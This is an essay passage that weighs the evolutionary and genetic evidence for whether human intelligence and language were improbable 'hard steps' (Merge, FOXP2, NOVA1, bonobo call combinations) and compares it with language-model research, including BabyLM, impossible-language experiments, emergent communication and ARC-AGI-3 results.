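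*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) compared this part of the genome in 70 human and 12 ape chromosome sets, and found 26 partial copies of *NOTCH2* in other apes. At least some of these arose independently of ours, and apparently none produces a stable protein. The human versions do because they have lost four letters of DNA near the end of the gene. Working copies appeared between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, around the time hominin brains began to grow quickly.

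The raw material for these genes therefore arose repeatedly, and a small mutation made it usable. Not every copy is essential, since a second copy of *NOTCH2NLA* has replaced *NOTCH2NLB* in a third of the human chromosome sets.

Another gene, *ARHGAP11B*, arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. *Brain and Immune System Part II* describes a later mutation, perhaps two million years ago, that sends its protein into mitochondria, where it stimulates the brain's stem cells to divide. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes a longer trend, in which extra copies of one protein segment drove brain growth in monkeys, apes and humans.

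We would expect to find genes like these if the brain had only grown larger. But biologists found many of them by studying the cells that make neurons, and tests on lab-grown brain tissue can show that a gene produces more cells without showing that it improves reasoning. Biologists could therefore more easily miss a gene that changed how people learn.

Some of the missing changes may lie outside genes, in *human accelerated regions*. These stretches of DNA stayed almost the same through long periods of animal evolution and then changed quickly in our lineage. In HAR1, the best known, only 2 of 118 letters differ between chickens and chimpanzees, but 18 differ between chimpanzees and humans. Many of these regions appear to control when and where genes are active, including in the developing brain. Changes in them could have altered the brain's wiring as easily as its number of cells, but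 geneticists do not yet know what most of the regions do.

### What Neanderthals could tell us

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size grew rapidly within the Neanderthal species, so part of that enlargement happened separately from our own. Enlarging the brain from its size in the last common ancestor of the two species therefore looks easy. Neanderthals should have inherited the genes *NOTCH2NL* and *ARHGAP11B*, since both are older than that ancestor.

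How Neanderthals used these brains is harder to establish. They hunted large animals, used fire and glued stone points to wooden shafts with birch tar. Archaeologists disagree about how much they used symbols. Ornaments and images are much rarer at Neanderthal sites than at those of later *Homo sapiens*, but our own species also left few in its first 200,000 years.

If Neanderthals could reason as we do, the decisive changes came before the two lineages split, and a larger brain may have been enough. If they could not, a human-sized brain was not enough, and something else changed within the last million years. Such a recent change would be much better evidence for a new algorithm than the neuron counts are, though the algorithm might still have been easy to evolve.

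### Reasoning about relations

The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human and animal minds differ in kind. In their view, many animals can learn that two things look alike, but only people can reason about relations between relations, regardless of what the things look like. This ability would help people draw analogies, theorize about hidden causes and think about other people's thoughts.

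In a common test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and must choose between two squares and a star with a triangle. Neither option contains a circle, so the animal has to match the relation "same". Chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" have passed, as have crows, and baboons after thousands of trials. A chimpanzee named Sarah, who had learned to use plastic tokens as words, also solved analogies such as key is to lock as tin opener is to tin.

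Penn and his colleagues reply that an animal can pass the matching test without understanding the relation. Two identical shapes contain less variety than two different ones, so the animal only has to match the amount of variety. This explains Sarah's analogies less well, although she may have relied on learned associations between familiar objects. In these experiments, some animals got further than the sceptics expected, usually with a great deal of training, but no ape has come close to the range of problems that people solve by comparing relations.

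The people in the comparison have also had years of language and teaching. Young children often fail the matching test. If tokens help chimpanzees pass it, some of the human advantage may come from having symbols rather than from a reasoning mechanism that apes lack.

Herculano-Houzel takes the opposite view to Penn and his colleagues, and thinks people differ from other animals in "the combination and extent of abilities". This dispute matters less to the question of hard steps than it seems to, because many small improvements can produce a difference in kind between two living species when the intermediate species are extinct. Penn's argument supports a hard step only if there is also reason to think that the improvements were useless individually or had to occur together.

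### What selection favoured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that evolution was hardly selecting for human abilities, so simple changes to a chimpanzee might greatly improve them. He adds that selection works mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of sharing knowledge goes to others. Selection also cannot favour a skill because it will benefit distant descendants. On this account, the gap between chimpanzees and people reflects what evolution selected for and is poor evidence of what was difficult. Christiano expects AI to improve more evenly, since developers will select for usefulness throughout.

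Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, assesses the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and considers three possible reasons why they have so little of it. He gives these rough probabilities of being the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability |
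|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without better general thinking and social skills | 40% |
| Selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| They are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

The second reason is closest to Christiano's. Speech is useless without a listener, and speakers may lie or get nothing in return for honest information. Ngo is not fully convinced, because altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, often beginning among relatives. If early forms of culture would have been even more valuable than altruism, it is odd that they did not evolve too. Still, he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

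Ngo was asking whether AI will improve suddenly, and his doubts weaken Christiano's argument less if it is read as a claim about how hard AI is to build. Under the first reason, culture becomes worthwhile once other abilities have improved, which requires nothing improbable. Even the third may mean only that general thinking has to come first. But neither writer has shown that the simple changes exist. If evolution needed a rare combination of mutations, selection for reasoning would usually have failed, and we would not see the failures because of the observer selection effect.

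Culture is a rival explanation for the gap in achievement between apes and humans, since a person who grew up without other people's knowledge might accomplish little more than a clever ape. The experiments by Lewis and Laland that Ngo cites suggest that small improvements in copying can matter a lot. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through 1 ÷ (1 − p) people on average, counting its inventor. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 people to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100, which gives people far more time to add improvements. Societies could therefore differ enormously even if the individual minds in them differ only modestly. We would still need to know how our ancestors became such good learners and teachers, and whether that change was rare.

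### What an engineer would have to add

If the human brain is mostly an enlarged ape brain, developers who had built the equivalent of an ape would need roughly three times as many artificial neurons to match a human, and more computation to train them. This would cost little compared with what they had already spent. Building the equivalent of an ape could still be hard, and enlarging a program with a different design might not have the same effect.

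If the main change was in what selection favoured, developers need suitable training tasks as well as size. They can reward reasoning and teaching directly, which evolution did not do. Ngo warns that they may find it hard to specify what they want, or may overlook a simple improvement for years. He gives only a 30% probability that they will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. He notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). Such mistakes could delay AI for decades, but researchers can correct them in far less time than the six million years that human evolution took.

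An undiscovered mechanism would be a more serious obstacle, because more hardware and better rewards might not produce it. The neuron counts, the pace of brain growth and the known genes are all consistent with the brain growing larger under changing selection, so they aren't evidence for such a mechanism. They are also weak evidence against one, because every method described here could have missed a small change in how neurons connect or learn. Language is the most common proposal for what such a change made possible.

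## Human language as a late hard step

Humans are the only living species with language, and every human society has it. Apes have learned to use signs and tokens, but none has learned to describe new situations in a series of sentences. Language may underlie our general ability to reason, in which case a single improbable change could have produced both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat language and human intelligence as one transition, the last of their four.

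It is uncertain how much reasoning depends on language. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess, so adults do not need language for every kind of thinking. But these people learned those skills with the help of language, and a species that never had it might not have invented chess or arithmetic.

### Merge

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that people are born with a capacity for grammar that other animals lack. In the version he developed with the computer scientist Robert Berwick, the core of this capacity is *Merge*, an operation that joins two items into a set. The set is itself an item, so Merge can join it to something else. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, give this example:

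the + book → {the, book}

bought + {the, book} → {bought, {the, book}}

Applying Merge again could add a buyer, and further applications could put the whole sentence inside a report of what somebody said. There is no longest sentence, because a speaker can always apply Merge again. The grouping also affects the meaning. An "old car factory" is an old factory that makes cars if the structure is {old, {car, factory}}, and a factory that makes old cars if it is {{old, car}, factory}.

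Merge can also join a phrase to something the phrase already contains. For example, it can turn {bought, {what}} into {what, {bought, {what}}}. Berwick and Chomsky use this to explain questions in which "what" comes first, although we understand it as the thing somebody bought.

Berwick and Chomsky believe that Merge appeared in a single step, because two items either form a set or do not, which leaves no partial version for selection to improve. In their fullest account, a mutation slightly rewired one person's brain. The benefit was better private thought, and speech came later. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that supporters of this theory date the change to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000. Berwick and Chomsky accept that many other steps came before it.

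Other linguists think Merge has parts. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, suggest that our ancestors could first join separate items and only later join a phrase to part of itself. Berwick and Chomsky reply that each of these abilities is plain Merge with a restriction added, so evolution would have started with the more complicated versions. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* objects that joining items in pairs, reusing the result and moving words to the front are separate properties, which need not have evolved together. Even if Merge is indivisible, selection could have gradually improved the memory needed to use it, because a brain that can keep track of three levels of nesting can express more than one that can manage only two.

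### One mutation or many

A trait can originate suddenly without being improbable. In a population of 10,000 people, any particular change to one letter of DNA appears about once every 300,000 years at the usual human mutation rate. If the change gives its carriers 10% more offspring, it has about a 9% chance of spreading to everyone. A lineage that needed only this change would wait three or four million years on average, so the step would be easy. If Merge came from a single mutation of this kind, the lucky part would be having ancestors who were only one mutation away from it.

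Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how our ancestors could have needed a great deal of luck to evolve nested language. Suppose it appears only when several gene variants are present together, and each variant is neutral by itself. Selection then doesn't spread the variants, so each has to become universal by chance. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.2% of the DNA letters they share, so a given letter has had roughly a 0.6% chance of changing in our lineage since the split. The chance that three particular letters all changed is about two in ten million, and for five it is less than one in 100 billion. The chance would be even lower if the combination brought no benefit without a large brain, which uses a lot of energy.

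This illustrates why the wait for language could have been immense, but it isn't evidence that it was. The result depends on how many combinations would have worked. If ten million different sets of three changes could each have produced language, at least one would probably have turned up. Nobody knows how many there were, just as nobody knows how rare workable algorithms are.

The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that language evolved gradually, as the eye did, because each improvement helped people communicate. Small children, tourists and speakers of pidgins (simplified languages that arise between groups with no common tongue) all get by with incomplete grammar. If partial grammars were useful, selection could preserve each change until the next one arose. The total wait would then be the sum of the waits for each change, rather than the much longer wait for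 all of them to occur at once.

Berwick and Chomsky had argued that the time available was too short for more than one mutation to spread. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues tested this claim in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020) by comparing the two routes mathematically. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's other assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most 15,000.

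A beneficial mutation has to occur and then has to spread, because most new mutations disappear by accident while they are still rare. If it raises the number of offspring by a fraction s, the paper's formulas give approximately:

share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least s = e^(−30s)

chance that such a mutation spreads to everyone = 1 − e^(−2s ÷ (2 + s))

| Advantage | Beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everyone |
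|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 1 in 8,000 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about 50 times as likely to spread as one with a 1% advantage, but such mutations hardly ever occur. De Boer and colleagues simulated populations that accumulated successful mutations until the total advantage reached 100%. A single mutation practically never sufficed. Runs typically took a moderate number of steps, and nearly all included at least one step with an advantage between 10% and 40%. By these formulas, the average step gives an advantage of about 6%, so reaching 100% takes about 16 steps.

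The short window does not rule out 16 steps either. A mutation with a 6% advantage takes about 4,000 years to become common, so 16 could spread one after another in about 60,000 years if each arose promptly. Several can also spread at once, which would shorten the total.

The figure of 30 in the first formula is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a small set of experiments on viruses, because biologists have no comparable data for people. The virus data suggested a value between 37 and 53, but de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. The model also equates a large change in the mind with a large gain in offspring. If Merge at first helped the people who had it only slightly, a single mutation could have produced it without being one of the extremely rare ones in the last row.

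The observer selection effect also limits what the model can show. If language could evolve either gradually or through a single large mutation, most species that have language took the gradual route, and we probably did too. But if Merge is indivisible, there was no gradual route. The rarity of the large mutation would then make language a hard step, but it would not be evidence against Berwick and Chomsky, because observers with language would exist only on planets where the mutation occurred. The model therefore undermines the claim that evolutionary theory favours a single mutation, but whether language was a hard step still depends on whether simpler versions of grammar were possible and useful.

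### Genes that affect speech

For a time, biologists seemed to have found a gene behind a recent change in language. In one family, 15 members across three generations had trouble with the rapid mouth movements of fluent speech and with producing and understanding language. In 2001, geneticists traced the disorder to a mutation in *FOXP2*, a gene that regulates other genes. A year later, two teams found that the human form of its protein differs from the chimpanzee form in two places. The surrounding DNA also appeared to show a *selective sweep*, the rapid spread of a favoured variant, within the last 200,000 years.

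A selective sweep leaves a trace because a favoured mutation carries neighbouring DNA with it as it spreads. Most people end up with nearly the same copy of that stretch, and the only differences are new mutations that few people have. This makes Tajima's D, a statistic that compares rare variants with common ones, strongly negative. But a growing population also accumulates rare variants, so geneticists have to compare each gene with the rest of the genome.

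The original study examined parts of the gene in only 20 people. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on the whole gene, using 53 detailed genomes from around the world and a second, larger collection. When they pooled the 53 genomes, about three-quarters of which came from people outside Africa, D was −1.31, among the lowest 5% of values in the genome. D was unremarkable when they tested Africans (−0.57) and non-Africans (−0.66) separately. The apparent sweep came from pooling the two groups, because African populations are genetically more diverse and adding a few Africans to a mostly non-African sample introduces many variants that look rare.

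Neanderthals had the same two changes in the protein, so these probably predate the split between our lineages, at least 400,000 years ago according to Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*. Atkinson and colleagues also looked for older selection by comparing the human and chimpanzee versions of the gene, but got an inconclusive result.

*FOXP2* still matters for speech, since losing one working copy can severely disrupt it. But mice, birds and fish have the gene too, and Fisher notes that mutations in it affect general cognitive skills less than speech. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports that none of 13 common variants predicted how well 812 people used language. *FOXP2* therefore looks more like one of many genes that help the brain learn sequences of movements than like a gene that gave our ancestors Merge.

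*NOVA1*, a gene that helps neurons edit their RNA, is a more recent candidate. One amino acid in its protein changed after our lineage split from the Neanderthals'. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) found the new version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. The databases are anonymous, so nobody can check whether the six people with the old version speak normally.

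The researchers gave mice the human version of the gene and recorded the ultrasonic cries of week-old pups separated from their mothers. They compared 41 pups with two human copies to 40 ordinary pups. Both groups called about equally often, but the altered pups made fewer calls in which the pitch jumps, and more of those calls were high-pitched. When courting females, 13 altered adult males varied the pitch of their highest calls more than 13 ordinary males did. Mothers showed no preference between recordings of altered and ordinary pups.

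The experiment shows that the human change can affect vocal behaviour in a mammal. It does not show an effect on grammar, because mice have none and their calls are mostly innate. The evidence that selection favoured the change is also weak. One test was barely significant (p = 0.046), without correction for the several tests the team tried. Another estimated an advantage of 0.08% per generation, at which the variant would take about 280,000 years to become common. Even if that estimate is right, the change spread too slowly to have caused a sudden revolution in thought.

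### When people could speak

All human populations have language, so if the capacity for it evolved only once, it probably existed before the first populations separated. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) collected 15 genetic studies of that first separation, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and everyone else. The studies' lower estimates range from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago, and their upper estimates from 110,000 to 210,000. Using the median values, Miyagawa and colleagues put the split at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000, and take this as the latest date by which the capacity for language had evolved.

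The argument assumes that a gene for language could not have reached the Khoisan after the split. But human groups kept interbreeding, and a strongly favoured gene can spread between them. If gene flow was too limited for this, the popular date of 80,000 years ago for Merge is too recent.

The genetic studies do not give an earliest date for language. Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language helped turn occasional symbolic behaviour, such as engraving and wearing shell ornaments, into a regular habit about 100,000 years ago. But people could have spoken long before they made decorations that survived. *The mystery of language evolution* warns that stone tools reveal nothing about their makers' syntax, and gives more weight to the late appearance of steady innovation. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech,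 which would make language at least as old as our common ancestor with them, about half a million years ago.

If they are right, language had more than five million years to evolve after the split from chimpanzees, so lack of time is no longer a reason to think it arose from a single mutation. The date does little to settle whether language was a hard step, though, because neither genomes nor ornaments show when the precursor stage began.

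### What bonobos combine

Research on bonobos suggests that one ingredient of language, compositionality, is much older than language itself. A communication system is *compositional* if the meaning of a combination depends on its parts and how they fit together. In the simple form, the meanings add up. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) gives the example of a blond dancer, who is both blond and a dancer. In the nontrivial form, one part modifies the other, so "bad dancer" doesn't mean a bad person who also dances. Earlier work had suggested that animals lacked this form.

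In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for both forms in wild bonobos using a linguistic method that infers meaning from use. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a computer can plot words as points, with similarly used words close together. For bonobos, the method uses the circumstances of each call instead of neighbouring words, and compares the position of a combination with the positions of its parts. The researchers concluded that bonobos rely extensively on combinations, including nontrivial ones. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, they infer that the common ancestor of humans and bonobos, which they date to at least seven million years ago, already did the same.

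The study was observational. Researchers have usually tested the meaning of calls by playing recordings and watching how animals react, which is slower but checks whether the listeners understand the difference. The presence of the same ability in two related species also does not prove that their ancestor had it. In Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet said that "we don't know yet if bonobos are special", because her team has not yet applied the method to other animals.

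If the result holds, combining signs so that one modifies another is not unique to humans. This makes a gradual origin of language more plausible, because it supplies an early stage that was useful by itself, but it does not show that the later stages were easy. "Bad dancer" joins words only once, whereas Merge must also be able to join the results of earlier joins, and the bonobo findings do not establish that any ape can do that. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* rejects such comparisons more generally, arguing that language is not the same thing as communication. On that view, an ape might have the mental operation without showing it in its calls, which also makes the theory difficult to test on animals.

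### Three ways language could be rare

Language might have evolved only once because the mechanism behind it was improbable, because social animals rarely benefit from it, or because animals with the mental capacity for language seldom have the voice for it. Only the first of these would be a design problem for engineers building AI.

The social explanation builds on the obstacles mentioned earlier, that speakers may lie or get nothing in return for honest information. *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* reports the linguist Derek Bickerton's view that a theory of language must also explain why people cooperate so readily with non-relatives. He thought it unlikely that one lineage of apes had developed two such unusual traits independently in about six million years. If language needed an unusual degree of trust, clever animals without that trust would not have developed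 language, even if their brains could easily have handled grammar.

Language is also useful for communication only if someone else can understand it. When de Boer and colleagues modelled a mutation whose advantage grew with the number of people who had it, the mutation was much less likely to spread, because the first carriers gained almost nothing. Pinker and Bloom's gradual account reduces this difficulty, since listeners can often work out sentences slightly more complex than those they produce. Berwick and Chomsky avoid it by proposing that language first benefited private thought. Whichever account is right, AI developers can have programs exchange messages without waiting for natural selection to favor communication.

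The vocal explanation is weaker. Apes have little ability to learn new sounds, but songbirds, parrots, bats and whales can, so vocal learning has evolved several times, and by more than one genetic route. *FOXP2*, a review of the gene, notes that whales lack both of the human changes to the protein, while some bats and carnivores acquired one of them independently. Vocal learning may be rare in animals that also have hands and live as apes do, but apes' voices alone cannot explain why they have no language. Deaf people have created sign languages with full grammars, and apes have hands to sign with. Computers do not need a voice either, because they can exchange text.

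These alternatives make the fact that only humans have language weaker evidence for an improbable mechanism, just as rare bodies weakened the same inference about technology. Suppose the three explanations are independent, each has a 20% probability, and any one of them would guarantee that only one species has language. If none of them holds, suppose the chance of that is 10%. Our being the only species with language then raises the probability of an improbable mechanism from 20% to 37%. Proof that the necessary social conditions are rare would lower it back to 20%.

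A mechanism that was unlikely to evolve might still be easy to engineer. If Merge is as simple as Berwick and Chomsky claim, programmers have had something very like it for decades. Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy designed in 1958, has a basic operation that joins two items into a pair, which can then become part of another pair. This operation was not enough to give Lisp programs human-level reasoning.

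Those programs lacked a good way to decide which items to join and what the results meant. Berwick and Chomsky note that joining separate items requires a search through the whole dictionary and every phrase built so far. A speaker who knows 20,000 words has about 200 million possible pairs to choose from before making any larger phrase, and most of them are useless. People choose well because they know a lot about the world and about what they want to say. If the rare change in our ancestors connected Merge to this knowledge, engineers need to make the same connection or obtain it from sentences people have already put together.

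## What language models show about the human step

A large language model is a program trained on sentences that people have already written to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by making one such prediction after another. Current models produce fluent, grammatical prose in dozens of languages, although nobody programmed any grammar into them. This may mean that the step to language is easy for engineers, or they may have only copied what the step produced, in which case we still don't know how hard it was to take.

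### How a network acquires grammar

During training, a network reads a text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Its error, or *loss*, depends on the probability it gave to the word that did come next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next word)

A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, 50% gives 0.7, and 100% gives zero. Training then uses backpropagation, described earlier, to work out how each weight affects the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network starts with random weights, and training repeats this process over billions or trillions of words.

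Language models learn grammar because it improves their predictions. If a text begins "The keys to the cabinet", a program that only counts pairs of neighbouring words will predict "is" after "cabinet". To predict "are", a network has to connect the verb to "keys", four words back. Most current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the learned weights. The design doesn't specify nouns, verbs or an operation like Merge, but if connecting verbs to their subjects lowers the loss, training strengthens the weights that make the connection.

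In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the idea that language models can't be linguistically competent because they learn statistics from strings of words, as simpler programs did. A network can learn the relation between "keys" and "are" even when other words separate them, which a table of neighbouring words doesn't record.

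Linguists can test what a network has learned by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) notes that this test works on models trained only on prediction, yet the same models appear unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. Analysing a sentence is therefore a separate skill from using one. Children also speak long before they can make such judgments, so Lupyan does not count the failure against the models' command of language.

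### Learning from people who already speak

Language models and children both learn from human sentences, so relying on them does not set the models apart. Apes raised among people also hear a great deal of language, and some have been patiently taught for years, but they have not acquired grammar. A transformer acquires it when trained on enough text. So if apes lack some mechanism that children use to learn a language, engineers have found a substitute for it.

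The substitute may work only because it gets so much text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) reports that developers typically train large models on trillions of words. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion. Such a slow learner would have been useless to our ancestors, so evolution may have needed a much more efficient one. If efficient learners are rare, the language step could have been hard for evolution even though engineers can get around it with more text.

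The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child hears. Entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track, and the organisers test the models' grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants presented easier material first, as a parent might, but this mostly did not help.

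This is good evidence that a network can learn much of English grammar from the amount of language a child gets, without a built-in Merge, but not that it can learn everything a child learns. The grammar tests mostly compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and a model can do well on them without being able to hold a sensible conversation. Entrants could also train a network on the same text many times, and they chose their designs knowing what the tests would measure. Still, if children's efficiency with grammar depends on a rare algorithm, it is odd that entrants came this close to matching it within a year by adjusting ordinary networks.

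### Languages that people cannot learn

Chomsky objects that language models reveal nothing about human language because they would learn an impossible language just as well. An *impossible language* breaks the constraints that all human languages are thought to obey. For instance, no known language forms a question by reversing all the words of a sentence, or puts a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. Chomsky explains this by proposing that the rules of grammar depend on nested phrases and not on word counts. A learner that picked up counting rules as easily as phrase rules would be a poor model of how a child learns language.

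Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the objection by systematically altering English text to create impossible languages. At one extreme they shuffled the words at random, and at the other they left most of the sentence alone but added a rule that depended on counting words. They trained copies of GPT-2 small, an early transformer, on each version and measured its progress at several stages. GPT-2 had more difficulty with the impossible languages than with ordinary English.

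*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* reports an even clearer difference. This 2026 experiment also used GPT-2 small, and the researchers had predicted no difference. The network reached a final loss of 0.83 on ordinary text, 1.63 on text with a negation rule based on parity (odd and even numbers), and 1.81 on reversed text. They trained only one network on each version, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs. The higher loss on reversed text is also puzzling, because a text and its exact reversal contain the same information, so a perfect predictor would have the same average loss on both. The gap must come from how GPT-2 learns or from some side effect of the set-up, such as the way software splits words into pieces.

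Studies of other languages and other alterations give Chomsky more support. *Anything Goes?* (2025) compared languages from several families and found that the models did not consistently learn real languages better than impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended Kallini's method and also found no stable boundary between real and impossible languages. GPT-2 often learned the impossible version of a language more easily than the real one.

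Researchers also disagree about what these experiments measure. Hunter, cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), objects that Kallini and colleagues never compared counting rules with rules based on phrases, which is the contrast Chomsky cares about. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls their ranking of languages from more to less impossible arbitrary, because linguists have no agreed theory of what makes a language impossible. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models had trouble with random shuffles but easily learned some shuffles that followed a fixed rule. Randomly shuffled text is hard for any learner because it leaves little to learn, so only the results for unnatural languages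 that follow rules bear on the dispute.

If language models share people's preference for grammatical rules based on phrases over rules based on counting words, linguists would have less reason to think that the preference comes from an innate Merge operation. If the models don't share it, they probably learn language differently from children. Neither result would show how improbable it was that the human way of learning language would evolve. Engineers could accept either result, because being able to learn impossible languages as well doesn't make a program worse at English.

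The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew a much stronger conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). He argued that the models learn syntax from text without the innate principles that Chomsky's school considers necessary. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that such models tell us as much about human language as aeroplanes do about how birds fly. Futrell and Mahowald defend a more modest use of the models, as tools for finding out what a learner can pick up from language alone. They also warn against assuming that the models of 2026 mark the limit of what this research can show.

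Piantadosi gives strong evidence that a learner could acquire grammar without innate rules. Since there may be several ways to learn a language, this is only weak evidence that human children lack such rules.

### Languages invented by machines

The first people to use grammar had no grammatical sentences to learn from. Experiments on *emergent communication* come closer to their situation because the networks get no human text. In a typical experiment, one network sees an object and sends a string of symbols, and another uses the string to pick the object out of a group. Both receive a reward if the choice is right. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the networks must settle on meanings by trial and error.

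Networks describing objects in ten colours and ten shapes could agree on a separate signal for each of the 100 objects, or they could combine 20 symbols, one for each colour and one for each shape. The second code is compositional, and it lets a network describe a red star even if it has never encountered one. Researchers can test for this ability by leaving some combinations out of training.

According to a review in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), networks develop shared vocabularies and, under suitable pressure, compositional codes. Researchers still debate how closely these codes resemble human languages. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes an attempt to make invented languages more like human ones by adjusting the settings of the game. Its measure of success was how well an invented language prepared a network to learn a human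 one.

Other researchers have made the setting more natural. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), the networks control agents that have to forage together, so they learn what to say while learning how to act. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) attributes shared conventions to cultural evolution. If repeated learning and transmission can make a code more orderly, less of the order in human language has to be explained by a sudden change in the brain.

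These results suggest that simple composition is easy to reach once communication is rewarded. That agrees with the bonobo research, although a code for red stars only adds meanings together, which is much simpler than putting sentences inside sentences. The designers also removed obstacles that our ancestors may have faced. They gave both networks the same reward, so neither could gain by deceiving the other, and they supplied a channel for symbols and a partner that was learning the same code. Even if networks invented a fully human-like language, it would therefore show only that the mental mechanism is easy to find, and the social conditions for language might still be rare.

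### Why copying may be enough

In the earlier example of a combination lock, a burglar who finds the combination written down can open the lock without searching. Human text is a little less helpful, because it contains the sentences that human minds produced but doesn't describe the mechanism that produced them. Training still has to find some mechanism that produces similar sentences.

Training on text makes this search much easier because partial success counts. A network that becomes slightly better at matching verbs to subjects has a slightly lower loss, and training can build on the improvement. On Berwick and Chomsky's account, evolution could not reach Merge gradually, because half of Merge is useless. But a network that learns from finished sentences can improve at predicting them long before it handles nesting well. So evolution could have had to find language in one unlikely step,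 even though engineers can reach it through gradual improvement. The success of language models fits this possibility about as well as it fits the possibility that language was easy to evolve.

Copying is therefore enough for language itself, and premise 3 of the evolutionary argument does not require engineers to repeat what our ancestors did. Aeroplanes show that engineers can build machines that fly, although they are not evidence of how easily flight evolved.

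It is less clear that copying is enough for human-level intelligence. Text might contain the results of human thinking but not enough information to learn how to think of something new. In that case, language models would repeat and recombine what people have written but fail at problems that nobody had solved. If the human step depended on a rare algorithm that text does not convey, we would expect to find evidence of it in how models perform on such problems.

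### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests how systems handle unfamiliar situations. Its simple video games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

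The scoring exaggerates the difference between poor and good play. To score a level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a capable first-time player needs by the number the model needs and squares the result, capping it at 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model can therefore score very low by completing levels slowly as well as by failing them.

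Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model retains between moves. In July, the official harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes OpenAI's own test, which preserved the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model under two ARC Prize harnesses. The standard one carried forward only the notes that the model saved, and the other also preserved its reasoning.

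| System, 2026 | Official or standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

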